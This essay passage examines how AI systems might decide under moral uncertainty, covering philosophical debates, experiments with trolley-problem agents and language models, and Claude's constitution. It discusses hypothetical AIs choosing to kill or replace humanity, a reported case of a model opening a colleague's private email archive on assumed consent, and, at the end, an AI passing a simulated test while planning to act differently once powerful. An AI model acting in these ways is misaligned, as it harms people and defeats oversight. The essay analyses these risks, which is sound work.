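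In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* (2017), Sepielli answers that a hedging rule describes an agent's best attempt at doing what it has objective reason to do. He would base the rule on the credences that the evidence supports, which may differ from the agent's own. Max then has no excuse if his evidence doesn't support his certainty. Weatherson replies with a dilemma in *Normative Externalism* (2019). If the standard is what the evidence really supports, it is external to the agent, who may be wrong about that too. If the standard is what the agent thinks the evidence supports, almost anything could meet it.

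The builders of an AI can largely ignore blame, because a machine that killed everyone by mistake would do the same damage whether or not anyone could fairly blame it. They need a procedure that is likely to do well when the machine can't tell which moral theory is true. Sepielli's "best try" is closer to that than anything in Harman's argument, which shows at most that a machine could do its best and still do something terrible.

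### Is it a fetish to care about rightness?

Weatherson's central argument is about motives. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner and, by assumption, she isn't mistaken about that. Her only reason to order the tofu would be a desire to avoid doing wrong, whatever that turns out to be. The philosopher Michael Smith called this kind of desire a fetish. A good person jumps into a river because a child is drowning, without also needing to think that rescuing children is right.

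The same motive looks odd when only the agent's own good is at stake, as with the man who could stop at an art gallery he won't enjoy. For him to go in just because it might be good for him, he would have to want "welfare", whatever that is, instead of the things that make up a good life, such as health and friendship.

If Weatherson is right, a different decision rule wouldn't fix Bostrom's proposal, because an AI whose only goal is to do what is right has Smith's fetish in its purest form. Weatherson's ideal agent would care directly about people, fairness and promises, and such an AI might not need a hedge to stop it from killing us. But someone would have to decide what it should care about and how much, and aiming at moral rightness was appealing because it spared the AI's builders that decision.

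MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good agent cares both about particular people and about whether her acts are right. If she cared only about the people, she would have no motive to change when she discovered that she had been acting wrongly. They also describe an agent who must press one of two harmless-looking buttons. She knows only that pressing either is right on one theory, and that pressing the second is wrong on another. She should press the first, although her only reason is that pressing the second might be wrong.

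Even if the motive is unattractive, some ways of acting on it can be better than others, just as with immoral motives. This reply is enough for an AI, because if its builders have made it want to do what is right, it needs some way to pursue that goal when it is unsure, however strange people may find the desire.

Weatherson allows that someone may reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free-riding. He objects only to avoiding it because it might be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think this concedes a lot, since a person can also be unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty, and can hedge between them. An AI could spare humans because killing them might be cruel or a betrayal. Weatherson answers that other considerations can easily outweigh such a reason if the vice is minor or unlikely. But an AI that follows this advice is again weighing how likely the vice is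 against how much it matters.

### Hedden's doubts about any rule

Brian Hedden thinks the search for a hedging rule will fail. In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), he focuses on expected choiceworthiness, which he calls MITE ("maximize intertheoretic expectation"). He considers it the only serious candidate, because My Favorite Theory leaves out the stakes and maximin leaves out the credences.

His first objection is that nobody has a principled way to set the exchange rates. Sepielli once suggested using outcomes the theories agree about. Total and average utilitarianism, for instance, agree about worlds with a single inhabitant. If the possible happiness levels are 10, 4 and 2, the first gap is three times the second on both theories, so both could give these worlds the same scores. But they also agree about worlds with two equally happy inhabitants at those levels, which score 20, 8 and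 4 by total happiness and 10, 4 and 2 by average. Making the scores match for these worlds instead would double the average view's weight, and making them match for worlds of 8 billion people would multiply it by 8 billion. Sepielli has since given up the proposal.

Another approach is to start from judgments about what an uncertain agent ought to do and work backward to the exchange rates. Riedener's theorem guarantees that suitable rates exist if the judgments are consistent enough. Hedden replies that he has hardly any such judgments. The approach also gives little independent support for sparing humanity. If the AI's builders choose rates to fit their judgment that it should keep a reserve, the rule will favor the reserve only because they already did.

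His second objection concerns theories that leave people free to choose. On many theories, giving $1,000 to charity is admirable but optional. Suppose a donor can send the money online, send it by mail, which is slower, or keep it. She may choose either method of giving over keeping the money, or keeping the money over either method. But if she gives, she ought to use the faster method. No scores can represent this, because if both methods tie with keeping the money, they must tie with each other. A rights theory could likewise leave the AI free to create digital minds or not, but require it to give them the best lives it can if it does.

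These are serious problems for expected choiceworthiness, but they don't show that every rule fails. Voting and bargaining don't need an exchange rate. The charity case is also a problem for the Borda rule, which needs each theory to rank the options consistently, but a pairwise vote can handle it.

Hedden also doubts that we need a rule for moral uncertainty. Facts about the world may be impossible to find out, but moral truths are in principle accessible, so ignorance of them is arguably a weaker excuse. This is little help to a person who must decide now, just as knowing that the thousandth digit of π can be calculated is little help to someone who must bet on it now. A superintelligence, however, might be able to find the answer.

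### Three AIs and humanity's chances

The first of three hypothetical AIs knows which moral theory is true. The second is 99 percent sure of one theory after a long inquiry, and AIs in its position are right 99 percent of the time. The third is as unsure as the AI in the example.

The first AI has nothing to hedge against if it has all its credence in one theory. My Favorite Theory, expected choiceworthiness and the Borda rule would then all choose that theory's best option. We don't know which theory this AI would find to be true. If the example's credences are well calibrated, there is a 40 percent chance that it would find the total welfare view true and choose Replace, and a 10 percent chance that it would find the suffering-focused view true and choose End life. Humans would therefore have a 50 percent chance of survival. By contrast, an AI with the original credences would be certain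 to spare humanity under several hedging rules, including the Borda rule and expected choiceworthiness with the example's scores.

The chance that humans die is as follows.

| The AI | My Favorite Theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | 50% | 50% |
| Is 99 percent sure of one theory | 50% | About 10% |
| Is as unsure as in the example | 100% | 0% |

A little doubt about the total welfare view is again enough for the AI to spare humans. If the second AI has 99 percent credence in that view and divides the rest among the other theories in their original proportions, Reserve has an expected score of about 0.997, against 0.99 for Replace. If it is instead 99 percent sure of the suffering-focused view, End life scores 0.99, against about 0.90 for Refrain, because sparing humanity loses much more value on that view.

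The comparison assumes that exactly one of the four theories is true and that the first AI identifies it without error. It also assumes that "well calibrated" means something here. If the total welfare view is true, it is necessarily true, so it can't be true 40 percent of the time. The figure would have to mean roughly that, of all the moral claims that deserve 40 percent credence on our evidence, about 40 percent are true, and nobody can check that. The hedging results also depend on scoring every theory from 0 to 1. If the AI counts lives instead, expected choiceworthiness can recommend Replace for certain, and humans would be safer with an AI that found the truth.

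An externalist wouldn't see the even odds as an objection. The table counts human deaths, and the moral theories disagree about how much those deaths matter compared with everything else the AI could do. If the total welfare view is true, it is a mistake for an AI to keep a reserve instead of replacing us. We might prefer the AI that keeps a reserve, but that wouldn't make it better, just as a court that always acquits wouldn't be better than one that always finds the truth merely because defendants preferred it.

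Expected choiceworthiness supports the externalist's conclusion here. An AI that finds the truth gets a score of 1 whichever theory is true, while an AI that keeps the reserve can expect only 0.87. A hedging AI that could easily find the truth would therefore do so and act on it. About three quarters of the 0.13 gain comes from the possibility that it learns the suffering-focused view is true and ends all life. The possibility that it learns the total welfare view is true contributes only 0.0004, although everyone dies in that case too. Hedging protects humans only while the truth is out of reach or hard to find. Anyone who wants humanity to survive regardless of the moral truth has to give the AI a different goal.

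### A rule for choosing rules

An AI that can't be certain of the moral truth may also be unsure which decision rule is correct. Weatherson illustrates the problem with an agent who divides her credence among three theories. Option A is right, but she thinks it is horrible and considers only the other three options. A score of zero means an option is permissible, and a negative score means it is wrong.

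| Option | Theory X, 50% | Theory Y, 10% | Theory Z, 40% | Chance it is permissible | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

She reads Lockhart, who recommends the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. Then she reads Sepielli, who recommends the option with the highest expected score, which is D. (Weatherson gives D's expected score as −2, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Unable to decide between the two rules, she adopts a third, which is never to do what a plausible rule ranks last, and so chooses C. She could doubt that rule too.

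The same thing could happen to an AI choosing between Replace and Reserve. Suppose it has 60 percent credence in My Favorite Theory, which recommends Replace, and 40 percent in expected choiceworthiness, which recommends Reserve. If it follows the likelier rule, everyone dies. But it could also average the rules' scores, weighted by its credence in each. Suppose My Favorite Theory scores Replace at 1 and Reserve at 0.999, as the total welfare view does, while expected choiceworthiness scores them at 0.4 and 0.87. The averages are 0.76 for Replace and 0.95 for Reserve, so humans survive. The AI must therefore decide whether to follow the likelier rule or average the two, which is much the same question as before.

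MacAskill and colleagues suggest moving up levels only until the agent reaches a question about which it has no doubts. If the AI is unsure which of the two rules is correct but has no doubt that it should average them, it keeps the reserve. They point out that someone who could be uncertain at any given level might still be unable to be uncertain at every level at once. Humans don't have the mental capacity for that, and even working out what uncertainty at the fourth level means is tricky. A superintelligence might have the capacity, so this is less reassuring in its case. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their procedure gives no answer to an agent with doubts at every level.

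Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, treats the regress as one of the three most serious worries about hedging. In earlier work he distinguished orders of rationality: an act can be rational relative to an agent's moral credences but irrational relative to its credences about decision rules. On this account, Reserve could be rational for the AI in the first order and Replace in the second without contradiction. But the AI can do only one of them, so its builders would still have to decide which order controls its behavior.

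Weatherson concludes from the regress that everyone has to be an externalist about something, because every theory eventually applies a standard to people who might sincerely reject it. As MacAskill and colleagues observe, even the principle "deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to people who don't believe it. Weatherson would rather the standard be about what is valuable in the world than about a technical method of handling doubt. On his view, the true moral theory determines whether the AI ought to choose Replace or Reserve, whatever the AI thinks about decision rules.

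Tarsney agrees that some standard must apply regardless of what the agent believes, but he thinks the only one needed is a principle of rationality that requires agents to act in line with their beliefs about what they ought to do. The AI's choice would then depend on its doubts about morality but not on its doubts about that principle. If the principle, properly stated, calls for averaging across moral theories, the AI ought to keep the reserve even though it has 60 percent credence in My Favorite Theory.

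The economist Philip Trammell has shown that the regress can sometimes resolve itself. His result requires choiceworthiness to be a quantity at every level, measuring how much better one option is than another, so it doesn't cover rules that only rank options. The rules the agent uses must also meet further conditions, which are too weak to single out any one rule. The scores for any finite set of options then converge on definite values as the agent moves up the levels. If the levels continue beyond every finite number, even weaker conditions are enough.

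The scores can converge without favoring humans. Suppose that at every level the AI has 60 percent credence in following the more likely rule from the level below and 40 percent in averaging the rules. At successive levels, the average score for Replace rises from 0.4 to 0.76, then 0.90, and approaches 1, while the average for Reserve rises from 0.87 to 0.95, then 0.98, and approaches 0.999. After seven rounds of averaging, Replace is ahead and stays ahead. If the AI instead had 60 percent credence in averaging at every level, including the first, the scores would settle at about 0.57 for Replace and 0.91 for Reserve, and humans would survive.

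### Staking everything on moral truth

There may also be no moral truth for the AI to find. Lukas Gloor explores this in a dialogue between Bob, who believes goodness must be independent of anyone's opinions, and an aligned superintelligence he has built to do good. The AI offers to work out what Bob would value if he were ideally informed, but Bob wants what is objectively right. The AI thinks the idea of objective rightness makes no sense, and sees a 0.2 percent chance that it is wrong in a way that would matter to an ideally informed Bob. Bob asks it to act on that 0.2 percent, because he doesn't think he cares what happens if the AI is right.

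The AI warns Bob that it would have to use most of the universe's resources to investigate, and could end up maximizing something like complexity or entropy. Bob asks it to handle the remaining uncertainty in the proper way, and the AI replies that there is no fact about that either. It could pick a method at random, but someone would first have to choose what to feed into the random number generator. Bob could exclude the silliest results by insisting that goodness concerns the well-being of sentient creatures, but then he would be relying on his own moral intuitions, which he had wanted to avoid.

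Gloor calls Bob's attitude metaethical fanaticism. It is a form of swamping, in which the possibility of moral truth determines the choice however unlikely it is. An AI that gave moral truth a 0.2 percent chance of existing, but thought nothing mattered without it, would act as though it were certain that moral truth existed. If it divided that 0.2 percent among the example's four theories in the original proportions, it would choose exactly as it did in the example. If the rule it used selected Replace, there would be a 99.8 percent chance that it was killing everyone for the sake of a moral truth that didn't exist.

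A more moderate agent might think that things matter more if there is a moral truth, but still matter somewhat if there isn't. Even if the chance of a moral truth is only 0.2 percent, that possibility outweighs the alternative if things would matter more than 499 times as much with a moral truth as without one. One reader of the dialogue, who accepts a version of the wager, suggested a factor of a million, or an infinite factor combined with a policy of ignoring probabilities below 0.01 percent. Either would still lead Bob to bet on moral truth. But the reader preferred to keep humanity's options open and reflect for decades or centuries before deciding. Gloor agreed that his dialogue doesn't refute these weaker wagers, and added that people who reject moral realism can also have good reasons to reflect.

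Häggström's fallback is for the AI to shut down if there is no moral truth, which requires the AI to accept at some point that there is none. Bob's AI would never shut down, because he has asked it to keep going as long as there is any chance that there is one.

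## How do these rules behave when built into machines?

Researchers have built several of these decision rules into machines, mostly as small programs acting in simple simulated worlds. None of their experiments put human survival at stake.

One of the closest examples is a toy problem from 2016 called Cake or Death. David Abel and two colleagues imagined an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake three people a cake or to kill them. The agent earns a reward of 1 for baking if baking is right, and 3 for killing if killing is right. If both are equally likely and the wrong act earns nothing, baking has an expected reward of 0.5 and killing 1.5. The agent can also ask a companion which act is right and then do it. If asking carries no penalty, this has an expected reward of 2, so the best policy is to ask first. The agent is maximizing expected choiceworthiness with an exchange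 rate of three to one, so without the companion it would kill whenever it had more than 25 percent credence that killing was right.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that this agent is moral only by accident. By "metanormative theory" they mean the study of concepts such as right, good and reason, not decision rules. The agent asks because asking earns the most reward on average, which they think has little to do with whether a policy is moral. Their standard is close to the externalists', since it depends on what is actually right. They also point out that killing is the right act in one of the problem's two cases, so an agent that asks and gets that answer will go on to kill.

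### Theories that vote on a runaway trolley

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman gave their agents a separate reward for each moral theory, equal to the action's choiceworthiness on that theory, and set the credences themselves.

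The agents moved around a small grid. An agent that reached a switch in time could divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would hit fewer people. In some versions, the agent could push a large man into the trolley's path, though one of these required it to lie to a guard first. In another version, it could set off a "doomsday" that harmed many people. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while a simple theory of duties counted only the harm that the agent caused.

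One of the two rules they tested was Nash voting. Each theory becomes a separate learning program with a budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step, each program votes for or against the available actions, and the votes it casts reduce its remaining budget. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. Nash voting differs from the Nash bargaining solution, also named after John Nash, in that the programs compete and make no deals.

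Variance voting prevents tactical voting. The agent estimates how much choiceworthiness each action will lead to on each theory, normalizes the estimates by their variance, and averages them. MacAskill and colleagues proposed this for a single choice, but a learning agent makes many, so Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent meets. This is a kind of broad normalization, limited to the agent's own experience.

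| Version of the problem | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley toward one person, or do nothing | The theory with more credence wins, however many people are on the main track | Diverts more readily as that number grows |
| Push the man, divert the trolley toward two people, or do nothing | Almost never diverts, though this is the compromise | Diverts if the credences are fairly similar |
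| The first version, plus doomsday | Doomsday makes no difference | Doomsday often changes the choice from diverting to doing nothing |

In the first version, Nash voting ignores the stakes because each program has only one choice to vote on, so it uses all its votes even if its preference is weak. Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent two trolley problems in a row without giving the programs new votes for the second. Since the programs had no information about how many people the second trolley would threaten, they saved votes when the first choice mattered less, and the rule became somewhat sensitive to stakes.

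The second version resembles the choice between Replace, Reserve and Refrain. Under utilitarianism, pushing the man scores −1, diverting the trolley scores −2, and doing nothing scores minus the number of people on the main track. Under the theory of duties, the same options score −4, −1 and 0. Diverting is nearly the best option on the first theory and not much worse than the best on the second. Nash voting, however, picks the top option of whichever theory has more credence, even if only slightly more. An AI that used Nash voting, and whose only theories were the total welfare view and the rights view, would choose Replace over Reserve once its credence in the total welfare view passed one half. Variance voting picks the compromise, diverting the trolley, whenever credence in utilitarianism is between about 23 and 88 percent, if there are ten people on the main track and the variance is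 calculated for this choice alone.

Variance voting goes wrong when doomsday is added as an option, even though neither theory would ever choose it. Utilitarianism scores doomsday at −300 and the theory of duties at only −10, so rescaling shrinks the difference between one victim and ten much more on utilitarianism than it shrinks the corresponding difference on the theory of duties. If the variance is again calculated from this choice alone, the agent needs more than 50 percent credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley when doomsday is not an option, and more than 77 percent when it is. The crueler way of replacing humanity distorted the Borda rule similarly. Ecoffet and Lehman note that a programmer could delete doomsday here, since it is worse than another option on both theories, but they don't see how to extend this remedy to more complicated cases.

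They also raise a danger they didn't test. Under Nash voting, a program might learn to create situations that matter enormously to its rivals, to make them use up their votes. In a superintelligence, the total welfare program could threaten people repeatedly until the rights program had no votes left, and then replace humanity unopposed.

Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend either variance voting or Nash voting for every purpose. They prove that variance voting respects unanimity and suspect that Nash voting doesn't. They also trained agents under many different credences, so that a designer could later change an agent's credences without retraining it. This is useful in a laboratory, but anyone who could edit the credences of a powerful AI built this way could change how it treated humanity.

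### Averaging the verdicts of language models

Kyle Bogosian suggested in 2017 that machines should maximize expected choiceworthiness. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a system that does this with three copies of DeBERTa, a small language model. They trained one copy each to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, using crowdworkers' judgments about well-being, duties and character, respectively. They gave the three theories equal credence because each has roughly equal support among philosophers. The system combines the models' scores using variance normalization over the available options.

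Takeshita and colleagues tested the combination of three models on short descriptions of everyday acts, where random guessing would be right half the time. The combination agreed with commonsense morality in 82.3 percent of cases, compared with 76.5, 71.5 and 77.1 percent for the individual models. They also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge its verdicts on 16 pairs of acts. The combination got 14 right, compared with 13 for Delphi, a model trained directly on commonsense moral judgments. All three students thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gives reasons.

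The higher score is weak evidence for hedging. Averaging several imperfect classifiers usually improves accuracy if they make different mistakes, whatever the task. The test also left out moral dilemmas, where the choice of rule matters most. The crowdworkers who supplied the utilitarian data had judged how good a situation was for the person described, not for everyone affected, so a model trained on their answers has learned little about when utilitarianism would sacrifice that person for others.

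In later work on the firefighting robots discussed earlier, Szabo and colleagues developed trimmed means, and *Accounting for Context* proposed credences that vary with the circumstances. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that gives priority to the theories someone believes more. In its example, utilitarianism favors stealing insulin and an absolutist theory favors waiting. If the two theories have equal priority, the planner needs another method to choose between them.

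With strict priorities, this is much like My Favorite Theory with less credible theories breaking ties, and it can't hedge either. Knoks and Slavkovik criticize a different learning system for ranking values in a fixed order, because the importance of a moral consideration depends on the situation. Keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner matters less than saving a drowning child, but it can matter more than giving the child some smaller benefit.

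### Can a language model choose its own rule?

A modern language model can follow a decision rule described in words, so researchers can offer it several to choose from. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, gave three models 37 approaches to moral reasoning, five of which concern moral uncertainty, and let them select as many as seemed relevant to each case.

| Approach | What it tells the model to do | Closest decision rule |
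|---|---|---|
| Monistic commitment | Reason only within the most defensible framework | My Favorite Theory |
| Multi-framework consideration | Compare several frameworks' conclusions without a single measure | None in particular |
| Probabilistic moral uncertainty | Judge how credible each theory is and choose the most probable answer | My Favorite Option |
| Optimization | Maximize expected value | Expected choiceworthiness |
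| Maximin reasoning | Choose what leads to the least harmful outcome | Maximin |

The instructions for optimization and maximin only loosely match the decision rules for moral uncertainty. They don't mention moral theories, so a model could follow both while considering only uncertainty about facts.

Lee and colleagues tested the models on 1,852 situations in six languages. Each situation came with descriptions of characters, and the model had to judge whether an act was acceptable from a character's point of view: yes, no or ambiguous. The answers were scored from 0 to 100 using macro F1, which gives each kind of answer equal weight. Across this test and two others, the menu raised one model's average score by 0.8 points and lowered the other two models' averages by 0.5 and 3.5. The researchers then trained each model on its own reasoning that had led to correct answers. With this training,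 the menu raised all three averages, by 4.2, 3.0 and 0.6 points.

Lee and colleagues also compared one trained model's scores with and without the selected approaches in the prompt. In English, including them raised the score by 9.6 points in cases where the model had selected probabilistic moral uncertainty, and by 4.9 points where it had selected maximin. Other approaches selected in the same cases may have contributed to these gains. In Korean and Chinese, the moral uncertainty approaches lowered the score. Lee and colleagues link this to a Confucian emphasis on definite obligations, but it could also reflect how well a small model reasons in each language.

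These models judged what a character would accept, given the character's stated values. They weren't deciding what to do about their own moral doubts, so the scores don't show which decision rule is best or which one a model would use on its own.

The models often did not use the approaches they had selected. In one case, a fire chief had let his firefighters take home wood from trees they had cut down, and the question was whether punishing him was acceptable to someone who valued both ethical standards and forgiveness. The model selected ten approaches but explicitly used only two, both of which favored punishment. It answered yes, though the correct answer was ambiguous. Annotators checked 20 cases in each of three languages and found that the model's reasoning used 52 percent of the selected approaches in English, 42 percent in Hindi and 32 percent in Chinese. Training raised these figures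 to 61, 52 and 37 percent, but sometimes the model just mentioned more approaches without weighing them against each other.

The selections weren't very stable either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, repeated selections by the same model scored 0.47, and selections by different models scored 0.26. If an AI's choice between My Favorite Theory and expected choiceworthiness varied this much, humanity's survival could depend on which run of the program made the decision.

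Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, tested a different kind of choice, between following a rule and simulating a bargain among the people affected rather than among moral theories. They gave four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule. They counted breaking the rule as correct in the half where it would do little harm and benefit everyone, and obeying as correct in the half where breaking it would do more harm and bring a small benefit to one party.

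In one of the harder cases, an assistant could rescue a valuable project by opening the private email archive of Chloe, a colleague nobody can reach. DeepSeek R1 refused when told to apply rules. When told to simulate a bargain, it reasoned that Chloe would consent because the project protected her job, and it opened the archive. Across all four models, simulated bargaining was almost always correct but used the most computation. Applying rules used little computation and worked well in the easy cases but often failed in the hard ones. Models that first chose between the methods tended to apply rules in the easy cases and bargain in the hard ones, using a moderate amount of computation.

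This shows that a model can adapt its method to the case when told how. It doesn't show that the model judges consent well, because a crude comparison of total benefits and harms would give the same answers. The difference matters for humanity because living people would reject Replace in a real bargain that left everyone as they were if talks failed, while a crude comparison would favor it if the AI counted the digital minds it could create. As in Chloe's case, the AI would also be predicting people's consent without asking them.

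### Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training, so the document influences systems that people use. The current version describes itself as "the final authority on our vision for Claude". It doesn't apply to every Anthropic model, since some specialized ones don't fully fit it.

Anthropic wants Claude to handle moral uncertainty with "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity", but the summary of the ethics section in *Claude's new constitution* names no decision rule. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. So a reader can't tell from the summary whether a Claude model with the example's credences would choose Reserve, Refrain or something else.

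The constitution also contains hard constraints, which are limits that apply whatever else Claude concludes. One forbids Claude to give significant help to a bioweapons attack. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), another forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity. If the AI in the example obeyed this constraint, it would rule out Replace and End life before comparing any theories. It would then not kill everyone even if it were certain of the total welfare view. The constraint might also forbid Reserve, if taking nearly the whole universe counts as disempowering people.

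But a written constraint protects people only if the model obeys it, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The company could also change the constraint. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic accepts that parts of its current thinking may look "deeply wrong in retrospect" and says it intends to revise the document.

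### The stated rule and the rule in use

In Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, the decision rule is part of the program. An agent may estimate the scores badly, but it can combine them only in the way its programmers specified. A language model has no such fixed step. Its developers can describe a rule in a prompt or a training document, but its behavior depends on what it learned, and the models that Lee and colleagues tested often didn't follow approaches they had just selected.

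We can therefore learn more about a superintelligence from the failures in these experiments than from the successes. Nash voting ignores the stakes of a single choice because of how the votes work, so a more intelligent AI that really followed the rule would ignore them too. But a good score on everyday moral questions is weak evidence of what a system would do with the power to remake the universe. Developers could ask the system to choose between Replace and Reserve in a simulation, but an AI that intended to replace humanity would have a reason to choose Reserve until it had the power to act.
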